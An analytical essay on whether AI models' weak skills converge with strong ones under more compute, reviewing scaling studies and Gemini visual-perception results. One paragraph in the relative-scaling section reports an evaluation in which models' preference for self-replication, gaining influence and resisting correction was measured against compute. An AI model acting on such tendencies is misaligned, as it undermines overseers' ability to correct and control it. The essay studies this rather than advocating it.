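Whether a scale has an upper limit can determine how the slopes compare before anyone collects data. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between frontier models and models trained on a small fixed budget. It proves that if a measure has an upper limit and two models climb the same curve at different exponential rates, their scores must eventually converge. On a measure without a limit, the gap may last or grow forever. The paper illustrates this with METR's data, where under the same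 underlying trend the gap in time horizon keeps widening, while the gap in success on tasks of fixed length eventually closes.

The same arithmetic applies to two skills in one model. Suppose both start with a horizon of one hour, and at each step the strong skill's horizon grows tenfold and the weak skill's threefold. If β is 1, METR's formula simplifies to h / (h + t), which gives these invented results for a four-hour task:

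| Step | Strong skill's horizon | Weak skill's horizon | Strong skill's success | Weak skill's success | Gap in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| 1 | 10 hours | 3 hours | 71% | 43% | 29 points |
| 2 | 100 hours | 9 hours | 96% | 69% | 27 points |
| 3 | 1,000 hours | 27 hours | 99.6% | 87% | 13 points |
| 4 | 10,000 hours | 81 hours | 99.96% | 95% | 5 points |

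The gap in success peaks early and then shrinks, though the weak skill never improves faster than the strong one in horizon or log-odds. A shrinking percentage gap is therefore poor evidence for parity once the strong skill is near 100%, because it would happen anyway. The reverse is more informative. Convergence requires both skills to have the same upper limit, so if the gap stops closing well after the strong skill has reached the top, the weak skill may have a lower ceiling. (Or its test may have a faulty answer key.)

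Fogelson and colleagues also give a reason why small gains near the top can be impressive. Suppose an answer consists of many tokens and the model must get every one right. If the error per token falls as a power of compute, as scaling laws suggest, then each halving of a small error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Under the same idealized assumptions, the 20-point gain in the opening example, from 20% to 40% accuracy, would take about 40 times as much compute, and the 7-point gain, from 90% to 97%, about 3,000 times.

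They advise choosing the measure by what people value. They describe one software engineer who checks a coding agent's work every few hours and another who wants to hand it the longest possible task. By the first engineer's standard, the two skills in the table end up nearly equal, but by the second's, the gap between them keeps growing. I think a claim about slopes is much stronger if it holds on both kinds of scale.

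### Compute, dates and generations

The horizontal axis needs as much care. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. As a result, total training compute tracks capability much less closely than pretraining loss does. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run. Compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because companies also use it to run experiments and generate training data, which the operation count for the final run leaves out.

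Ho and colleagues tried to separate compute from algorithms with a second formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is the number of training operations, k is the return on compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and training data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a single training recipe but varying compute. The average k was 0.168, or about 0.39 units of capability per tenfold increase in compute. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year, more than half of the total annual gain of 0.55. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. That figure is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

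Ignoring b gives the wrong slope. Compute has recently grown by 0.7 tenfold increases a year, so dividing the annual gain of 0.55 by 0.7 would give 0.79 units per tenfold increase, about twice the slope within a Llama family. Treating a slope estimated from release dates as a compute slope would produce the same error for any skill that better algorithms had improved.

Better data and better model designs may not help every skill equally. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data were worth 12 times as much compute, and six years of better designs were worth 3.7 times as much. The ten benchmarks they used were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice. Better data partly means a different selection of text, and a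 selection that helps with such questions could do little for spatial reasoning or taste. So a skill might have a steep slope by date and a shallow one by compute, or the other way round. Gains from better algorithms also can't always be separated cleanly from gains from compute, because many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

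Plotting skills against dates causes further problems. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that progress on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* roughly doubled in speed for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's only in late 2025. A trend line through the best model at each date therefore switches between companies. If the new leader had neglected some skill, that skill would seem to stall even though no company's models had got worse at it. Release dates also lag behind development. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which it released later. The rate of progress over time can also depend on the measure used. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that progress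 on measures of capability did not speed up to match.

Model generations are the least regular unit. Among the three Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same loss, the score on Anthropic's capability index rose more than twice as much from the second model to the third as from the first to the second.

Testing both skills on the same models avoids much of this. In the opening example, the weak skill gained 77% as much log-odds as the strong one, and that ratio is the same whether the two models are a year, a generation or a hundredfold increase in compute apart. Researchers can therefore study parity without choosing a horizontal axis, as long as they can justify the vertical one. By contrast, a forecast of when a weak skill will reach the human bar uses only one test, so it needs no common scale, but it does need a reliable measure of what drives the improvement. To find out how much of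 the improvement comes from compute, researchers need models that share a training recipe and data and differ only in scale.

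## What happens to weak skills when only compute is varied?

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with the same architecture and training recipe, 85 on each of three public datasets. CommonPile contains only openly licensed text and is rich in academic and legal documents. DCLM Baseline is a filtered crawl of the web, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with machine-written rephrasings.

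Compute budgets ran from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. At each budget, the researchers trained models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text to keep the total number of operations the same, and used the best split between size and text to represent that budget. They chose training settings by fixed rules based on the model's width and the budget, which makes it less likely that a skill would seem not to improve with compute only because a large model was badly tuned.

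### A slope for the gap itself

Held and colleagues assume that the error on any kind of text falls as a power of compute, E(F) = αF^−β. F is the number of operations, and a larger β means faster improvement. Dividing the weak skill's error by the strong skill's gives another power law:

G(F) = E_weak / E_strong = γ × F^Δβ, where Δβ = β_strong − β_weak

Here γ sets how far apart the two skills start, and Δβ is the slope of the gap. The gap narrows when Δβ is negative and widens when it is positive. Held and colleagues interpret Δβ only when a statistical test shows that its sign is unlikely to be due to chance.

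For example, with Nemotron-CC, the loss on science and engineering (STEM) questions in MMLU, an academic exam, fell from 2.45 to 1.56 between the smallest and largest compute budgets. The loss on humanities questions, which include law and philosophy, fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to STEM loss therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03. This happened over two tenfold increases in compute, so Δβ is about −0.048, which means each tenfold increase cut the ratio by about a tenth.

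The ratio of two losses is a stricter measure of convergence than the difference between them. If losses of 3 and 2 both halve, the difference falls from 1 to 0.5, but the ratio stays at 1.5. Held and colleagues prefer the ratio because a small difference in loss between large models can still mean a large difference in what those models can do.

### Academic subjects converged, but some dialects fell behind

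The weaker subjects also gained on STEM with the other two datasets:

| Training data | Subject group | How much worse than STEM at 10¹⁸ | At 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | Humanities | 29% | under 5% |
| CommonPile | Social sciences | 16% | under 5% |
| CommonPile | Other (including health and business) | 19% | under 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | Humanities | 21% | 12% |
| DCLM Baseline | Social sciences | 8% | 2% |
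| DCLM Baseline | Other (including health and business) | 4% | about equal |

For academic knowledge, then, the transient view was right even about parity, at least over this range. How much of a gap closed depended on the training data. Models trained on filtered web pages closed less than half of the humanities gap, while models trained on a collection with a lot of academic and legal writing closed nearly all of it.

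These are gaps in loss, and gaps in exam scores may behave differently. Held and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU follows loss along an S-shaped curve, so two subjects can converge in loss while a model is still close to guessing on both. The same curve also fitted models from other developers. Question format mattered too. Compute explained 28% of the variation in loss when the researchers scored only the letter of the answer, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the option. They attribute much of the erratic behaviour reported by Lourie and colleagues and others to choices like this one.

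Regional varieties of English showed a wider range of outcomes. Held and colleagues compared the loss on written English from several countries with the loss on US English. As compute grew, the gap narrowed for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English, and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. The models got better at predicting every variety, but more slowly on the two whose gaps widened. The gaps are modest. With DCLM Baseline, all four varieties stayed roughly 3% to 8% behind US English. The slopes correlate strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers who were online in each region when linguists collected the samples. Models probably gain fastest on the varieties most common in their training text.

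Held and colleagues then varied model size and the amount of training text separately. When they enlarged the model but kept the text at 10 billion tokens, the gaps between varieties shifted much as before. When they kept the model the same size and added text, all the varieties improved together and the gaps hardly changed. Training a small model for longer may therefore improve all skills without helping the weaker ones catch up. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that only larger models learn rare tasks.

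Held and colleagues also tested the same models on questions from Anthropic about risky behaviour, measuring the probability they gave to the risky answer. Answers in favour of self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence became more likely as compute grew. Answers in favour of scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or became slightly less likely, by at most 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. These results concern tendencies rather than skills, and the experiment didn't cover how later training affects them. Still, they show that some behaviours can barely change in models whose academic knowledge is improving quickly.

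### The best score that a given amount of compute can buy

Training 255 models at frontier scale would be far too expensive, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used models that already existed. They combined about 5,000 published evaluations with 2,400 new ones, mostly of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They kept the tests and the scoring fixed, but couldn't do the same for the training recipes. To get around that, they estimated the best score attainable at each level of compute and ignored the average:

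1. For each model, they recorded its benchmark score and the pretraining compute of the base model behind it. Hundreds of models can share one base, so they have the same pretraining compute but different later training.
2. They fitted a curve intended to have 98% of the models below it. The fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below, which pushes the curve towards the top of the cloud.
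3. They gave the curve an S shape with an adjustable floor and ceiling: score = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀ C). C is the pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor and y₀ + L is the ceiling.
4. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If about 98% of the newer models are still below the curve, the boundary is stable. If many more are above it, newer recipes are getting more out of the same compute.

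Using the single best model at each level would have been riskier. One model built on the smallest Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model from the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate why, but they note that an isolated high score like this can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked questions.

The boundaries at 10²⁴ operations, and what happened to them over time, were as follows:

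| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Rose somewhat, mainly early on |
| BBH | Assorted reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge, harder than MMLU | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition mathematics | 53.9% | Rose clearly |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Stable |
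| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the share of newer models below the old curve was within two points of 98%. This is a fairly weak test because most of the periods were only three months long. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, three months of progress would be equivalent to only about 1.6 times as much compute, which would hardly move an S-shaped curve. The 2,400 newly tested models are better evidence because they include releases up to March 2026. The old boundaries still held for them, though there were exceptions, mainly in mathematics. On the four stable tasks, a year of new recipes for open models apparently added little to what more pretraining compute could already achieve.

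The difference between the tasks seems to come from training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so later training raised their scores only a little. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, pretrained models were far below the boundary, and later training raised their scores the most.

### What a ceiling means for catching up

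The top of each fitted curve is the highest score that more pretraining compute can produce, so a weak skill whose ceiling is below the human bar won't reach that bar through more compute alone. How much better training recipes can raise the ceiling depends on the task. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score for models with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the period their data covers. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models' poor results on hard mathematics in 2022 therefore reflected their training recipes rather than their size. On MMLU-Pro, larger models have kept their advantage. One plausible reason is that a small model can't store enough academic knowledge in its parameters, however well developers train it.

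Two weak skills with the same score can therefore have very different prospects. A skill that behaves like competition mathematics can catch up without more pretraining compute once developers find the right training. A skill that behaves like MMLU-Pro improves mainly when developers train larger models, which also makes its progress easier to forecast.

(The choice of scale matters here as well. In percentage points, a larger model now helps more on MMLU-Pro, because small models have little left to gain on MATH. In log-odds, size still had the larger effect on MATH, 0.76 per unit of log size compared with 0.47.)

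When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to frontier models, scores on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA questions, rose clearly with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not. Something other than pretraining compute, most likely reinforcement learning, separated the best models from the rest in mathematics.

Three patterns accounted for about 95% of the variation in how models differ across the six tasks. Only the largest rose clearly with compute, and the boundaries for the other two were almost flat. So compute seems to drive a single, general kind of improvement, and the remaining differences in models' profiles seem to have other causes.

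The method requires the curve to rise or stay level, so it can't detect a skill that gets worse with compute. Also, nobody assigned the compute budgets at random. Developers who used more compute may also have had better data and more skilled staff, and the slope of a boundary could partly reflect those advantages.

### Problems that get longer

Benchmark questions vary in difficulty in ways that are hard to control. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, avoided this by using four tasks whose difficulty is simply their length, n:

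- Addition: find the sum of n whole numbers between 0 and 100.
- Brackets: decide whether a string of n brackets is properly nested.
- Index: name the item at a given position in a list of n numbers.
- Parity: decide whether a string of n zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones.

Five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, each attempted 100 problems at each length, up to n = 500. The teacher, problems and sampling settings were the same for all five. The number of parameters varied, which is related to compute but isn't the same thing.

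Success fell off exponentially as problems got longer:

success = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

The quantity ν is the characteristic length that a model can handle. With a start of 100% and a floor of zero, a model with a ν of 100 would solve 37% of problems of length 100 and 14% of problems twice as long. Laber and colleagues then estimated how ν grows with the number of parameters, N, assuming that ν is proportional to N^β. These are the results at the recommended sampling setting, using whichever version of the analysis predicted unseen results better:

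| Task | Exponent β (95% interval) | ν at 1.5 billion | ν at 70 billion | Growth in model size needed to double ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) | 26 | 363 | 2.7× |
| Index | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) | 75 | 679 | 3.8× |
| Parity | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) | 25 | 103 | 16× |
| Brackets | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) | 27 | 34 | about 20,000× |

An exponent of 1 would mean that a model twice as large could handle problems twice as long. All four exponents are below 1, so the length grows more slowly than the model. For addition, each doubling of the model multiplies the length by 1.61 but takes twice as many new parameters as the doubling before, so each added parameter contributes less. The returns on compute are smaller still. If a developer increases the training text in proportion to the model's size, compute grows with the square of the size, and a model trained with ten times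 as much compute could handle addition problems about 2.2 times as long.

The exponents matter more for whether skills stay level with each other. The smallest model could handle addition, parity and bracket problems of about 25 to 27 items. At 70 billion parameters, the lengths were 363 items for addition, 103 for parity and 34 for brackets, so the longest was more than ten times the shortest.

The low exponents for parity and brackets appear only when the analysis accounts for guessing correctly. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses is right half the time. On long bracket problems, the larger models fell to about 50%, while the smaller ones were close to zero because they often failed to give any answer. Assuming the same floor for every model counts this guessing as skill and gives both tasks an exponent of 0.69, the same as addition. Allowing each model its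 own floor lowers the exponents to 0.25 and 0.07 and predicts the unseen results far better.

Neither task's slope is definitely zero, though. Both intervals include zero, but they also include slopes large enough to matter, and the exponent for brackets was 0.26 or 0.28 with other sampling settings. There were also only five models, and their differences don't come from size alone. The largest was built on Llama and the others on Qwen, and the 14-billion-parameter model handled index problems about twice as long as the 32-billion one did.

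The slopes did not match a theory that classifies problems by how much information a language model has to carry from one part of its input to another. Parity and index are easy by that standard, and Laber and colleagues conjecture that addition and brackets are hard. But addition had the steepest slope and parity one of the shallowest. All four tasks are trivial for a model that can write and run a few lines of code, so a shallow slope here needn't hold back a model with tools.

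For a problem of a given length, larger models' correct solutions were about as long as those of smaller models. Training a larger model therefore extended the range of problems it could solve but didn't reduce the inference compute each solution needed.

### Letting the same model work for longer

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute kept the models fixed and varied only the inference compute. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model had the same software, prompts and token limits. Each could summarize its earlier work when it ran out of space and submit up to 999 answers, and only the best answer counted toward its score. In half of the runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was right.

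The researchers compared scores at the budget that evaluators typically use with scores at a much larger one. Because the increases in budget varied so much, the last column converts each gain into a slope:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
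| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little, but the budget rose by only 37% and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench is the outlier, since 625 times as many tokens raised its score by a third of a point. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of its problems, so each is worth about 8 points, and because the gain varied widely between models.

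Cybersecurity performance also improved strongly with more compute. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten tested models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low level, while the much stronger Mythos Preview apparently had little room to improve because it had already completed most of the steps.

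A skill with a low score can still improve steeply with more compute. With the full budget, a single run succeeded on 42% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 67% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but the exam scores had gained far more from the extra tokens. The gain seems to depend on whether a model can do something useful with more time, such as running code, checking a result or trying another approach. Longer reasoning won't supply a medical fact that the model never learned.

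That is only one possible explanation for the HealthBench result. McFadyen and colleagues warn that "apparent flattening may still conceal headroom". When they split the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the success rate on HealthBench rose from 50% to 78%, while on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by less than 3 points. The HealthBench figure counts a question as solved if any of the ten attempts scored above a fixed mark, so a doctor or patient would still need a way to pick out the good answer. Still, the models could produce much better answers than the flat curve suggested. The AI grader may also have missed some improvements. In some runs, models reached a good answer and then made it worse, which other researchers have also found with longer reasoning.

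The slopes also changed between generations. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving at larger budgets. A skill that gains little from extra inference compute in one model may therefore gain clearly from it in the model's successor. On HealthBench, however, even the newest models levelled off within the typical budget.

### Small models and convenient tasks

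Most of these tasks were easy to study, but that doesn't make them important. Programs can generate and mark addition and bracket problems in any quantity, and the academic exams already had answer keys. None of the four studies measured the kind of taste that Mollick found lacking in Fable 5.2, or the judgement needed to run a long project. HealthBench probably comes closest, because physicians wrote its marking criteria, but it covers only one profession and single conversations.

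Scale is the other limitation. McFadyen and colleagues tested frontier models but varied only inference compute. Laber and colleagues used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the most common base model in Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard data had 8 billion. Held and colleagues had the best control over training, but their largest runs used about a millionth of the 10²⁶ operations that a frontier model may need. If the humanities trend in their Nemotron-CC models continued to that level, the loss on humanities questions would fall to about half the loss on STEM questions. That is hard to believe, so the trend probably bends somewhere between those two scales.

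## Is visual perception flat or only slow?

Visual perception is one of the most cited examples of a skill that scaling doesn't fix. Models that can prove new theorems still miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph, and some researchers blame how the models are built rather than their size. If they are right, scores on visual tests should stay flat as models advance. If perception is only improving slowly, scores should rise, but less steeply than on text tests.

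*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) examines visual perception across model generations, starting with an adapted version of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. On this standard IQ test, the average person scores 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 114 and 145 on verbal comprehension and between 139 and 150 on working memory. On perceptual reasoning, five of the six scored between 50 and 58, below the first percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81, at the tenth percentile.

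Scores that close to the top and bottom of a scale leave little room to measure progress. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore wrote nine multiple-choice subtests with 428 questions in total, many of them much harder than the human versions. The longest sequences have 1,600 items, compared with nine in the human test.

| Subtest | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | Choose the right definition of "investiture" |
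| Algebra in words | 39 | Three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses. What balances one yellow triangle? (One purple cross) |
| Sequence matching | 18 | Find the exact copy of 6, 3, 5, 8, 7, 9 among similar strings |
| Sequence reversal | 18 | Turn 5, 1, 1, 8, 1, 1 into 1, 1, 8, 1, 1, 5 |
| Number sorting | 18 | Turn 1, 6, 8, 6, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 4, 6, 6, 8 |
| Number and letter sorting | 18 | Put Q, F, H, F, 8, 4, 1, Q, R, 5 in order, numbers first |
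| Pattern completion | 45 | Choose the figure that continues a visual pattern, such as one in which a quantity keeps doubling |
| Algebra in pictures | 39 | Solve a balance puzzle from a drawing of the scales |
| Missing part | 49 | Say what is missing from a picture of a person (the nose) |

They gave all nine to six Gemini models from Google, with these results in percent:

| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
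|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Algebra in words | 46.2 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Sequence matching | 66.7 | 72.2 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sequence reversal | 38.9 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Number sorting | 61.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Number and letter sorting | 50.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
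| Pattern completion | 28.9 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Algebra in pictures | 30.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 92.3 | 97.4 |
| Missing part | 53.1 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 79.6 |

OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-5.4, showed a similar unevenness in visual reasoning, although two of the six couldn't take images at all.

### The missing-part test

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that visual-perceptual organization, the skill behind the missing-part test, "remained largely stagnant". They suspect a basic limit in the models' architecture and suggest that more data and compute may not solve the problem. Models may lack the internal picture of the world needed to identify which parts of a scene are essential. They also mention a less drastic possibility, that the training material contains too little of the right visual information.

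The six models got 26, 27, 26, 31, 34 and 39 of 49 pictures right, so "stagnant" describes the first three well but not the next three. The log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.24 from the first model to the last, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Visual perception may have been improving even across the first three models. A straight line fitted to the six scores on the log-odds scale rises by 0.24 per model and predicts about 24, 27, 29, 32, 35 and 37 correct answers. Every actual score is within about three pictures of that line, and on a test of this length luck alone typically moves a score by about three pictures. Slow, steady improvement across all six models could easily have produced these results.

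The order of the models also makes the start look flatter. Flash is Google's smaller and cheaper tier, and two of the first three models are Flash models. The Pro models' score rose in every generation, from 27 to 31 to 39 pictures. The Flash models scored 26, 26 and 34. With so few questions, even the Pro models' first gain could be luck, but neither tier's score stayed flat for more than one generation.

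We can't calculate a slope against compute from this, because Google doesn't disclose how much compute it used to train each model. If Gemini 3.1 Pro took a hundred times as much as Gemini 1.5 Flash, the slope would be about 0.6 in log-odds per tenfold increase. That is close to the slow skill in the earlier worked examples, which needed 7.6 tenfold increases to get from 30% to 95%. If it took only ten times as much, the slope would be twice as steep. Either way, some of the gain probably came from better data and training methods.

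The results also don't show how far the models are from people. The new subtests have no human scores, so a score of 79.6% could be close to human performance or well below it. All six older models scored at the 0.1 percentile on the original picture-completion test, but that test used different pictures.

### Slow compared with which skills?

The missing-part test has the smallest log-odds gain of the five subtests for which the calculation is possible. (The four sequence subtests ended at 100%, where log-odds is infinite.)

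| Subtest | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra in pictures | 66.7 | 4.45 |
| Algebra in words | 51.3 | 3.79 |
| Pattern completion | 51.1 | 2.29 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | 2.12 |
| Missing part | 26.5 | 1.24 |

Correcting for guessing raises the missing-part gain to 1.50 but doesn't change the order. The comparison with vocabulary depends on the scale. The missing-part score improved seven times as much as the vocabulary score in percentage points, but a little over half as much in log-odds.

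The log-odds figure for vocabulary also depends on very few answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 8 of the 184 words wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got one wrong. If the newer model had missed three words, the vocabulary gain would have been 1.0, which is less than the missing-part gain, so which skill seems to be improving faster depends on two multiple-choice questions. The difference between the missing-part test and pattern completion could also be due to chance. Only the two algebra tests improved so much more that chance is an unlikely explanation.

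Algebra in pictures is also a visual test, and it had the largest gain of all. Whatever held back scores on the missing-part test therefore did not affect every visual test, so the result does not show a general divide between language and vision.

### The same algebra in words and pictures

The two algebra subtests are the closest thing in the study to a controlled comparison. Both use the same underlying equations, one presenting them as a written description of balanced scales and the other as a drawing. A model that solves the written puzzle but not the drawn one can presumably do the algebra, so the difference between the scores mostly reflects how well it reads the picture.

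From the oldest model to the newest, the models solved 6, 13, 7, 8, 1 and 0 fewer of the 39 problems when given pictures instead of text. Over the first four models, the gap in log-odds doubled from 0.66 to 1.36, and someone who looked only at those models could reasonably have concluded that reading drawings was a lasting weakness. The gap then shrank to 0.43 with Gemini 3.0 Flash and disappeared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 38 of the 39 problems in both forms.

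Galatzer-Levy and colleagues regard the slower start of the picture version as the clearest sign of an architecture that favours language. But the gap closed within the period they studied, so if there was an architectural limit, Google was able to remove it. Google may have changed the design of its models without publishing the change. In that case, scaling the older design might still not have been enough, as the lasting view holds.

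Model size alone probably doesn't explain the step that closed most of the gap. The picture algebra score rose from 27 to 36 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, even though the newer model belongs to the cheaper tier. Pattern completion rose from 28 to 38 out of 45 between the same two models. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness profiles, which use a different test, also showed a large gain in visual reasoning between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3 generation seems to have improved vision in particular, and better training is a more plausible cause than more parameters.

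On problems of this difficulty, a visual skill that had lagged for several releases caught up completely. The tie at 38 out of 39 does not prove that the models now read drawings as well as text, because both scores are close to the maximum and harder problems might bring the gap back.

### Does a larger network see shapes better?

Researchers suspected that architecture limits machine vision before today's chatbots existed. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reported that networks trained to recognise objects could detect local pieces of an outline but were poor at detecting how the pieces fitted together. Convolutional networks analyse images in small overlapping patches, and they tend to rely on surface texture where people rely on overall shape.

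Kato, He and colleagues updated the comparison in *iScience* in September 2026, with more than 200 networks of different designs. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories so that only some of the usual cues were left, according to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026). Some images were plain black silhouettes. Others showed texture without an outline, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept the detail but destroyed the overall shape. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

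Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the paper attributes the gap to a difference in visual strategy, not to a lack of data or scale. However, neither news account gives results by network size, so they don't establish whether larger networks came closer to human performance. Every network fell short of people, but the larger ones could still have done much better than the smaller ones, in which case scale would be narrowing the gap.

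We can't get the missing slope by comparing studies from different years either. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in 2026, found that people correctly classified objects by shape in 87% of trials, compared with 35% for five top-performing networks. That gap is large eight years after the 2018 result, but the two studies used different images and tasks. The people and networks in the newer study also did slightly different tasks. The researchers told the people whether to judge by shape or texture, while for the networks they measured the probability given to each.

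Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, takes the strongest position, arguing that the preference for texture comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data won't remove it. The argument covers only purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes in one direction through the layers. Models like Gemini are transformers, a different design, so even if Kayyam is right, the argument may not apply to them.

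### Why one test date gives only a level

Several benchmarks from autumn 2026 show that perception was still weak. *HumanSightBench* (2026), for example, found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 questions chosen because people find them easy. But scores from a single date can't show how fast a skill is improving. A score that is 60% today might have been 58% two years ago, or 10%, and the two histories lead to opposite forecasts.

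*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known of these benchmarks, which has 544 questions. Models must, for example, count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to answer four related questions correctly in each of four attempts, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

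The 73% is a share of the errors, and that share can grow while perception improves. Suppose an older model makes 40 visual errors and 60 text errors, and a newer one makes 20 and 7. Visual errors have halved, but their share has risen from 40% to 74%. A large share shows that perception now lags behind the other skills on the test, but perception could have stayed flat or improved more slowly than the rest.

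Retesting older models on the same questions would give a biased slope because of how the questions were chosen. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Some questions were therefore included only because one of these models made an unlucky mistake, which lowers the five models' scores. Newer models were not part of the selection, so comparing them with the original five would exaggerate the progress.

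The measured level also depends on the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests how well models read scientific images, using 161 tasks that each model attempts three times. A task counts only if all three attempts are right. Under that rule, the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, although it solved around three-quarters of the tasks at least once. A slope would mean little if the earlier and later scores used different rules.

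Inspecting images more did not reliably improve accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although the Claude model used its tools 3.6 times as often. In one task, models had to estimate a protein's weight from its position in a laboratory image. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six steps. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times over 27 steps and answered incorrectly, apparently because it measured the position of the printed label instead of the faint spot.

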